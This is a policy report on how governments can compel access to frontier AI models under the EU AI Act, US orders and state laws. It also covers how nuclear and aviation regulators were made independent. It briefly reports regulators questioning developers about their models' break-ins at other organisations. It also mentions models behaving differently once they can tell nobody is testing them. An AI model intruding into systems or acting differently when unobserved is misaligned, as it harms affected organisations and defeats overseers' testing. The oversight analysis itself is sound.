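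Companies can rarely refuse a request on the grounds that it covers trade secrets. The company hands them over and marks them as secret, and the authority must then protect them. Legal privilege, which protects communications with lawyers, is an exception, but EU courts interpret it narrowly in competition cases. Under judgments from 1982 and 2010, it covers advice that independent lawyers qualified in Europe give on a company's defence, but not advice from in-house lawyers. The Commission might therefore be able to obtain a memo written by an American developer's general counsel even if an American court would protect it. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit a breach.

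The AI Act's articles on information requests mention neither privilege nor self-incrimination, so the courts may have to decide how far these judgments apply. But a developer could not withhold a bad test result by sending a copy to its lawyers, because privilege protects legal advice, not the facts behind it.

### Documents and answers under Article 91

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that the AI Act requires developers to prepare, including details of how they built the model, or anything else it needs to assess their compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that national authorities can ask the AI Office to request information for them. Christoph calls the power to request information the foundation of the enforcement system, because the Office cannot judge compliance without reliable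 information.

The Act sets no minimum or maximum time for a reply. Under procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, officials set a deadline after weighing the developer's interests against the need for speed. They can extend it if the developer asks in time and gives good reasons. Lawyers may answer for a developer, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

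Article 91 does not let officials search offices or question employees. The Commission can inspect companies unannounced under another law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, but that power has not guaranteed quick answers. Officials inspected the online retailer Temu in Ireland in December 2025. In 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu had failed to comply with several requests for information, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

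### Access to the model under Article 92

The AI Office can also test a model directly. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

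The Commission can then request access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or by other means, including source code. The July rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They specify that access can extend to the model's weights and the computers that run it, and can include every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

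Two of the rules address ways a developer might comply in name only. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, so a company cannot offer one too slow for serious testing. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. British officials had to negotiate this protection with each company.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can find them through an open call or choose them directly from the scientific panel. Most panel members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and look at the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A stricter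 rule might leave the Commission with few candidates, because some of the organisations best able to test frontier models earn money by testing them for developers.

### Fines under Article 101

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for intentionally or negligently refusing access to a model, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

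Suppose that Corvane, an invented developer, had a turnover of €8 billion last year. The Commission could fine it up to €240 million, because 3 per cent of its turnover is more than €15 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million, so the limit would be €15 million, or 7.5 per cent of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million.

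Corvane's maximum fine is worth about 11 days of sales, and the company might prefer to pay it if delaying a launch would cost more. The maximum also lags behind sales growth, so if Corvane's sales tripled this year, €240 million would be only 1 per cent of them. The fine for a first refusal would probably be below the maximum, because the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

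In competition cases, the Commission can add a penalty for each day a company refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but the paragraph that grants the power lists only fines, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could charge Corvane by the day. Corvane could challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, but under the EU treaties the decision would stay in force unless the judges suspended it.

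### How the Commission has used its powers

For a year before August 2026, developers had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not fine them for noncompliance. In March 2026, an official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger developers hesitated even over the summary of their training data that was already mandatory.

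The first formal requests, of 24 August, were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition law, a company risks a fine for answering a simple request falsely but not for ignoring it. The AI Act makes no such distinction, but the Commission seems to have adopted a similar two-stage practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a developer does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for silence only after that.

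Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers would prevent people or AI from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and what they did with the evaluators' recommendations. The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had failed to publish the training data form or to answer informal requests.

According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin, the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about their models' break-ins at other organisations, after judging the documents both companies had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

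By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. About five months after the companies disclosed the break-ins, the Commission had not gone further than Article 91 requests. Its powers had produced answers that voluntary cooperation had not, but the quality of those answers is not publicly known.

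### The American reporting duty of 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on military supplies, to require reports from AI developers. It applied to companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected model weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

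In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the Act to compel developers to report. That September the department proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to report every quarter and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Some critics argued that Congress never meant the Act for routine surveys of a commercial technology.

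Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule or a court had decided the objection. He could end the reporting duty without a vote in Congress because Congress had never voted on it. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, which is less time than some of the models it was meant to cover took to develop.

The order had other weaknesses. Under the Defense Production Act, the penalty for deliberately withholding information was a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the fine would have been trivial for a large developer. The Act also made the reports confidential by default. The order required developers to hand over test results but not to let government testers use the model, so CAISI still depended on its voluntary agreements for access.

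The Commission's powers are more durable because they come from a law that the European Parliament and the member states adopted. EU legislators can weaken such a law, as they did with the 2026 omnibus, but that took a proposal, months of negotiation and a public vote.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both put their main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. California defines a catastrophic risk, broadly, as a risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new frontier model, the companies must also publish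 a report that summarises their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

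California's emergency office also normally receives confidential summaries every three months of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. These are useful because lawyers in Europe still dispute whether the AI Act covers models that developers haven't released.

The state offices cannot demand a model or order a test. Developers write the reports themselves and can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but California requires them to describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The penalties are small for the largest companies, since a $1 million fine would equal roughly an hour of Corvane's sales.

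Still, the laws make some omissions riskier for developers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not disclose for months whether the British institute had tested the model. Under California's law, the state's attorney general could sue a large developer that did not disclose the role of its outside evaluators or misled the public about it.

### A refusal two weeks before release

Suppose Corvane plans to release a new model in two weeks. It offers government testers the finished product but declines to supply a version without safeguards, which the testers want because a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. Corvane may have a good reason to decline, such as fear of theft or a lack of engineers to prepare that version.

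The British institute, or CAISI under its voluntary agreement, can ask again and tell ministers or officials. It can also spend the two weeks attacking the safeguards, which would reveal some of what the model can do if it breaks through. Otherwise it learns that the safeguards held for two weeks, but very little about the model's abilities. Corvane then releases the model. The testers can keep attacking the public version, and can publicise the refusal if their parent department allows it.

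The Commission could demand a version of the model without safeguards. If Corvane's own engineers use one, the July rules on employee-level access seem to cover it. If no such version exists, it is less clear that the Commission could make Corvane build one, but it could request the weights and have its own experts try to remove the safeguards.

The Commission would still struggle to get the version before the launch. The AI Board usually meets every few months (Uuk reports that after its November meeting it expected to meet next in early March), so the Office would have to consult it in writing. Officials would also have to draft a decision and give Corvane a reasonable time to comply. The timetable below assumes that they hurry, and all its figures except the release date are estimates.

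| Time from the refusal | Voluntary reviewer | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Repeats the request and attacks the safeguards | Demands Corvane's own test results and consults the Board |
| Two weeks (release) | Has tested only the protected version | Has perhaps received the results and ordered access |
| Three to eight weeks | Keeps attacking the public version | Obtains and tests the unprotected version, if Corvane complies |
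| Six months or more | Can ask for the next model | Can fine Corvane if it still refuses |

Corvane's lawyers might also argue that the Commission has no power over an unreleased model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, and the July rules let it keep a model off the market in an emergency. A developer must also tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A court might not settle the question before Corvane is ready to launch.

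The emergency power may also be hard to use. To block the launch, the Commission needs signs of both a breach and a risk of serious damage, and the best evidence of the risk might be the version that Corvane is withholding. Corvane's own test results could serve as evidence instead, so the Commission should ask for them on the first day.

The Commission may therefore know little more than the voluntary reviewer on release day. But it can still obtain the unprotected version later, and restrict or recall the model if the tests go badly. If Corvane expects this, it has less to gain from refusing.

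### Objections to compulsion

Legal demands may make developers more guarded. Engineers who would explain a weakness on the phone may say nothing if their employer could be fined for it, and testers may get only a carefully worded letter from a law firm. The Commission's procedures may add to this caution. A developer that volunteers documents to the Commission for formal proceedings against another company agrees that they may go into the case file, where the other company's outside lawyers and experts could read them under strict conditions.

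Voluntary answers can be guarded too, as the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic apparently were. A reviewer with access to the model can run its own tests to check what a developer's lawyers write. Such checks matter because, as think tanks and researchers point out in an open letter summarised by Uuk, the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, evaluation results and the computing power used in training. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers, which gives employees another way to correct a misleading answer.

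Security is a harder objection. A reviewer that collects the weights of several frontier models becomes an attractive target for spies, and a thief could remove the models' safeguards. The July rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols, but no protocol makes theft impossible. It would be better to leave the weights on the developer's computers, where the Commission's experts could run most tests with an employee's level of access and logging turned off.

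American developers could also face conflicting laws. The June 2026 suspension shut out foreign testers. If the Commission had already been able to demand access then, Anthropic might have had to choose between a European fine and an American penalty.

A government could also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. Answering repeated demands is expensive even if they never lead to a charge. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked the US Federal Trade Commission's demand for documents from Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Given the administration's dispute with Anthropic, an American developer could reasonably worry about similar retaliation.

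Court review helps, but it costs money and comes late. Fixed rules, such as those in the 2023 order and the state laws, leave less room for favouritism because they apply to every developer above a threshold, regardless of a president's opinion of its chief executive. But thresholds based on computing power go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. The Commission has more discretion, but it could reassure developers by publishing how many demands it sends to each company and on what subject.

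### Combining the two routes

Bank supervision shows that regular cooperation and compulsory powers can coexist. British supervisors meet the managers of large banks throughout the year and get most of what they need by asking. Under a 2000 act, they can also demand documents or require a report from an outside expert, usually at the bank's expense. Because the banks know about these powers, supervisors seldom have to threaten to use them.

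The AI Act allows a similar relationship. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before demanding information or access, and the Commission must take a developer's earlier commitments into account when setting a fine. Developers have also continued to make voluntary offers. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe.

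The Corvane example suggests that a legal power needs preparation to be useful before a launch. A statute could require developers to supply both the protected and unprotected versions of every new frontier model a fixed time before release, say 30 days. Testers and engineers could still agree on the practical details, and missing the deadline would be a breach without a new decision. In Europe, the Commission could save some time under the existing law by drafting a standard access decision and consulting the AI Board on it in advance.

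Britain and the United States could add a legal power to demand information without giving up their agreements with developers. The daily contact that led to repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic could continue, and testers would have less reason to soften a report for fear of losing access to the next model. Engineers who worried about fines would probably be somewhat less candid with the testers. A legislature could limit this effect by fining developers for withholding or falsifying information, but not for weaknesses that they report themselves and promptly fix.

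## Nuclear regulators before and after separation from their promoters

Others may still be able to delay or soften a reviewer's conclusions even if the reviewer has the power to demand documents or a model. The closest long-running precedent is nuclear power, where governments separated safety reviewers from officials who wanted the technology to succeed. The United States did this in 1974 after years of argument, and Japan did it in 2012 after a disaster. The American regulator's experience since 2025 also shows how much a statute can protect a regulator's independence when a president wants faster approvals.

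### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible both for encouraging companies to build reactors and for deciding whether those reactors were safe. The AEC had five commissioners and was not part of any department, so its conflict of interest was between its own two duties.

In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that the worst accident at a reactor could kill 3,400 people. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the work in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors that companies were planning, and the figure rose to as many as 45,000. The AEC did not publish the update, and released the papers only in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. The figures needed careful explanation because they described an extremely unlikely event, but that did not justify withholding them for eight years.

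The AEC division that developed reactors also controlled much of the safety research and its funding, and the division's head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new type of reactor called the breeder. In small-scale tests of emergency cooling in Idaho around 1970, most of the water failed to reach the core, and the regulatory staff had little research of their own to draw on. At long public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified about doubts that their managers had not passed on.

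The oil crisis made Congress want a single agency for energy research, which gave it a second reason to split up the AEC. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 moved the AEC's research and promotion to a new administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The act gave licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

### What the NRC gained

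The president nominates the NRC's five members, and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the 1974 act, the president could remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The act also gave the NRC its own research office, so regulators no longer had to ask the promoters to pay for safety tests.

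The NRC's decisions became easier to follow. A 1976 law required multi-member agencies to hold most meetings in public, and the NRC came to publish commissioners' votes and reasons, which showed who had overruled the staff and why. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an older committee of outside experts, kept its statutory role and published its advice.

Since 1990 Congress has required the NRC to recover most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, though Congress still sets the total. Unlike a developer that volunteers a model for testing, a reactor owner needs a licence, so it cannot withhold the fee to punish an unwelcome finding.

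Separation did not immediately change the staff's outlook. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. It also thought that the NRC's five commissioners managed the agency badly, and recommended replacing them with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss. President Jimmy Carter kept the NRC's five-member structure and gave its chair more power.

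A later case shows how a regulator can weaken its own finding without an order from a politician. In autumn 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The NRC then let the owner run the plant until mid-February. During the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. That conclusion became public because the inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the agency.

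### Japan's regulator inside the economy ministry

Japan set up its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office was supposed to check NISA's work.

After the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011, Japan's parliament appointed an inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa. Its 2012 report called the accident man-made. NISA and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but TEPCO did not act and NISA did not require it to. Regulators had earlier told operators they did not need to plan for a long power loss, then asked them to write the justification. The inquiry obtained the evidence for this only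 by using its legal power to demand documents, after NISA failed to answer several requests.

The inquiry described the relationship as regulatory capture. Operators knew more than the regulators and used their industry federation to resist stricter rules. Regulators worried that new requirements would undermine earlier assurances of safety and help people who were suing to close plants. This evidence comes much closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than a shared background would, because it includes the industry's efforts to weaken the rules.

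NISA's place in the economy ministry only partly explains its weak oversight, since the Nuclear Safety Commission sat outside that ministry and was no more demanding. When Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012, it changed much more than the regulator's parent ministry.

| | NISA, 2001 to 2012 | Nuclear Regulation Authority, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Inside the economy ministry | Commission attached to the environment ministry |
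| Leadership | A ministry official | Chair and four members, chosen by the prime minister with parliament's consent |
| Security of the leaders | Ordinary civil service posting | Five-year terms, with dismissal only on listed grounds |
| Instructions | Under the economy minister | Members decide independently by law |
| Staff | Moved between promoting and regulating | Barred in principle from moving to promotional offices |
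| Meetings | Largely internal | Mostly public and streamed online |

The authority has used this independence. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal under the post-Fukushima rules. But the authority has still faced pressure through the choice of its commissioners. Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist on the authority whom operators had criticised as too strict, left in 2014 when his initial two-year term ended. The government filled one of that year's two vacancies with a nuclear engineer who had received money from the industry.

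In 2023 the authority approved a change that let reactors run beyond 60 years. Its staff had discussed the plan privately with economy ministry officials. Because the vote was open, the public knows that one member voted against the change and that another, who voted for it, complained of being rushed.

### The rule in the Convention on Nuclear Safety

Most countries with nuclear power have agreed by treaty to separate nuclear regulation from promotion. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996, requires each state to have a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff, and to ensure "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

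The Convention requires regulation to be separate from promotion but does not prescribe a structure, so a state can keep its regulator inside a ministry and argue that the two are effectively separate. Japan did so for years with its regulator, NISA. In 2007 experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy promoters, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. States enforce the Convention by reviewing one another's reports, and a poor review carries no penalty. The Convention also does not address pressure from a president who wants more reactors but belongs to no promotional body.

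### White House control of independent agencies

On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) before publishing them. The heads of these agencies must accept performance standards from the president's budget director and create a post for a White House liaison. The opinions of the president and the attorney general on questions of law bind the agencies' staff. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy.

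A test report is not a rule, so OIRA would not normally review one. The order's section on spending matters more for findings because it lets the budget director adjust how an agency spends its appropriation and, within the law, forbid spending on a particular activity. A White House could use this power to stop a line of testing before it produced a finding.

Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, dealt with the NRC alone. The Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gives its terms:

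- The NRC must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months.
- It must revise all its regulations, working with the White House budget office and a team from Trump's cost-cutting programme, and finish by 23 November 2026.
- It must reconsider the principle that owners keep radiation doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit.
- It must cut staff overall, and shrink its outside safety committee to the legal minimum.

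Three weeks later, on 13 June, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Behr (2025) notes in *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership* that Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020. President Biden later made him chair. The dismissal email gave no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

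Supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, called the dismissal arbitrary and warned that the uncertainty could delay new reactors.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump dismissed Hanson, the removal clause in the 1974 act still depended on a 1935 Supreme Court ruling. In *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court held that President Roosevelt could not fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for a cause listed in the statute. Nine years earlier, in *Myers*, it had upheld a president's power to fire a postmaster. The justices distinguished the two cases by reasoning that FTC members did mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" work and did not wield the president's executive power.

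Later judges found that distinction hard to maintain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) traces the decline of the 1935 ruling. In 1988 the Court remarked that the FTC's powers would now be considered executive at least to some degree. Between 2010 and 2024 it repeatedly declined to extend the ruling. In 2025 it let Trump's dismissals at the National Labor Relations Board and the FTC stand while the cases continued.

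On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down FTC commissioners' protection from removal by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, for not fitting the administration's priorities. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. The Court treated the FTC's work of writing binding rules, judging cases and suing companies as executive.

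The decision formally covers only the FTC, and its effect on other officials varies.

| Officials | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|
| FTC commissioners | President can dismiss them at will |
| Members of other commissions with similar powers | Not before the Court, but their protection has probably gone |
| Federal Reserve governors | Still protected, under *Trump v. Cook* |
| Judges of bodies such as the Tax Court | Question left open |
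| Members of bodies without executive power | Question left open |
| "Inferior officers", who work under a department or agency head | Not addressed, though older rulings allowing some protection may be at risk |

The NRC belongs in the second row because it makes rules, grants licences and fines companies. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the ruling will "almost certainly" invalidate the protection at other independent agencies, so a commissioner in Hanson's position would now be unlikely to win in court.

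The exception for the Federal Reserve is narrow. According to the Troutman Energy Report (2026), the Court upheld its governors' protection by five votes to four, reasoning that the country's founders wanted to keep monetary policy free of political interference. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the ruling is provisional and the case returns to the lower courts. A new safety regulator could hardly claim the same history, which the Court traces to the first national banks.

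The fifth row matters most for a body that only tests and reports. The Court repeated an older distinction between the power to sue and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. The Court used the distinction to illustrate that an office can exist without executive power, but did not decide whether the people who hold such an office can have job protection. A reviewer that published findings but could not block a model would have a better argument for job protection than the NRC has. That argument would be much weaker if the reviewer could also fine a developer for refusing access.

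Congress can still set an agency's procedures, demand a quorum or require a supermajority, so that a decision needs a vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can also slow an agency or stop it from acting. They would not prevent a president from dismissing the minority members and leaving their seats empty.

### The NRC in 2026

The NRC had all five commissioners again by May 2026, when they testified together about its budget at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Bradley Crowell, a Biden appointee, said that the order's scope and very short deadlines risked undermining its own aims. Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator also appointed by Biden, feared that the NRC might let "schedule pressure" drive outcomes. Both presumably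 knew about Hanson's dismissal, so the threat of losing their jobs had not kept them from speaking frankly.

By then, the public could no longer see how the commissioners voted on the new rules. Ho Nieh, the chairman since January, confirmed that the NRC held no public vote before sending proposed rules to OIRA or after getting them back. He explained that under OIRA's process, the votes counted as part of the government's internal deliberations. Joining this White House process made the votes confidential without the repeal of any law on openness.

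Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for the list of votes, and Nieh agreed to provide it. In September the senior Democrats on two spending subcommittees asked again for the vote sheets and for any formal dissents by NRC staff, in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

Whitehouse also asked about a three-member steering committee that manages the rewriting of the rules. Two members are senior NRC officials and the third is on loan from elsewhere. No commissioner attends the committee's meetings. Nieh called it ordinary project management, said it did not write the rules, and told the senator there was "no shadow commission". He did not clearly say whom it reports to. The arrangement resembles CAISI's reported informal line to the White House, but the NRC's commissioners still vote on the rewritten rules.

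Other changes weaken the separation of 1974 more directly. In October the NRC finished a rule that lets companies support a licence application with tests and analyses from reactor programmes at the energy and war departments, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work, so the rule formally allows the promoter's evidence into the regulator's decisions. Trump had gone further in his order, telling the NRC not to revisit risks the departments had already dealt with. Under the final rule, applicants must still meet every NRC requirement and point out differences between the test reactor and the commercial one.

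In November the NRC narrowed the work of its outside safety committee to new designs and issues that matter for safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. Sparing experts routine cases makes sense, but someone has to decide which cases are routine. Public hearings will also start before the staff finish their technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule*, 2026), so objectors may have to begin arguing without the staff's conclusions.

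In its most disputed proposal, made in July, the NRC would drop the principle of keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and use fixed thresholds instead. It maintains that the public would still have adequate protection (Rowe 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*). Scientists disagree about the harm from very low doses. But the president had announced in 2025 that the model behind the principle lacked a sound scientific basis, so the NRC had to consider a technical question that its superior had already answered publicly.

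Meanwhile the agency has lost experienced people. The GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, found a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the NRC special powers in 2024 to hire quickly and pay more, but the agency had used neither. Whitehouse complained that the proposed budget would also cut funding for the NRC's inspector general, the office that investigated Davis-Besse, by nearly a quarter.

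No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a safety finding on a particular reactor. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Nieh publicly defended the NRC's autonomy, and Nieh told the Senate that the agency makes its safety decisions independently of the energy department. But with fewer votes on record and fewer staff, outsiders would find it harder to notice a softened finding than they would have in 2024.

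### The case that the NRC was too cautious

Trump's order rests on a serious argument that an insulated safety regulator has a lasting reason to ask for one more study, because it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity a plant would have produced. Its files also leave out the people who breathe the smoke from a coal plant built instead. The NRC also charges applicants by the hour, which gives it little financial reason to hurry.

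The order's main evidence is that companies completed 133 of the reactors the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, while only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because electricity demand slowed in the 1970s, construction costs soared, and for about three decades American companies sought permission for almost no new plants. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies finished only two and abandoned or shelved the rest, mostly because of cost and cheap natural gas.

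Recent results give the critics better support. In 2026 the NRC renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee, said that two years earlier a renewal normally took almost twice as long and cost almost twice as much. The NRC also issued TerraPower's construction permit months early. If these reviews were as thorough as earlier ones, the old process wasted a lot of time. Crowell cautioned that the NRC had so far handled roughly one such application at a time.

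Congress had begun to correct the problem before anyone was fired. In the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. TerraPower's chief executive, quoted by Whitehouse, said that the regulator had been a concern four or five years earlier and was already improving then. Legislators can therefore make a cautious regulator faster by publicly changing its mandate. The 2025 orders and Hanson's dismissal may have added speed, but they also gave the White House influence over unrelated matters, such as whether commissioners' votes are public.

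### Where the comparison with AI fails

A reactor stays in one place for decades and cannot operate without a licence, and NRC inspectors work at every operating plant. An AI developer can release a model to millions of people in a day and replace it within months. Even with the 18-month limit that Trump imposed to speed up the NRC, an AI reviewer using the NRC's procedures would often publish its findings after people had stopped using the model.

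The government also had its own nuclear experts, because the AEC developed reactors itself, so Congress could transfer experienced staff from the AEC to the NRC. Private companies developed frontier AI, and they hold the models, the computers and most of the experts. Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would separate it from a government promoter but leave it just as dependent on the developers. The NRC can also spread its fees across many licence holders, while a handful of AI companies would pay most of any similar charge.

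Engineers can estimate how often a reactor pump will fail and calculate the consequences. Testers of AI models have no comparable way to predict what a determined attacker will get out of a model, or what the model will do once it can tell that nobody is testing it. Findings about AI models therefore rest more on judgement than typical findings about reactors do, and a superior who wants to soften one can more easily present the change as a reasonable difference of opinion.

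## How aviation separates accident findings from certification

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both judges whether a reactor is safe and decides whether it may run. American aviation gives these jobs to separate bodies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why aircraft crash, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, decides which designs may fly. The NTSB is separate from the department, which protects its findings from interference by officials they might embarrass. The FAA is less independent of industry, because it relies on manufacturers' own employees for much of its certification work.

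### Why the Safety Board left the Transportation Department

Congress gave crash investigation to the Commerce Department in 1926 and in 1940 moved it to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which also regulated airlines. In 1967 Congress set up the NTSB inside the new Department of Transportation, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The NTSB was nominally independent, but it investigated accidents in industries that its parent department regulated.

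The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation. Congress stated in the act that accident investigators must examine other agencies' rules and may have to criticise those agencies or their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2007) adds that separation avoided the appearance of a conflict of interest.

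The president nominates the NTSB's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. By law, the NTSB must send Congress its budget requests, testimony and comments on bills at the same time as it sends them to the White House, and no official may require it to have them cleared first. CAISI and the British institute have no such right.

### Influence without the power to regulate

The NTSB cannot regulate transport or bring enforcement cases. It publishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes to those who could prevent similar ones. When it sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, whose department includes the FAA, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires a written answer within 90 days. The secretary can accept the recommendation, accept part of it or refuse it, but must give a timetable for whatever the department accepts and detailed reasons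 for whatever it refuses. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the answer online. The secretary must also report to Congress every year on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines.

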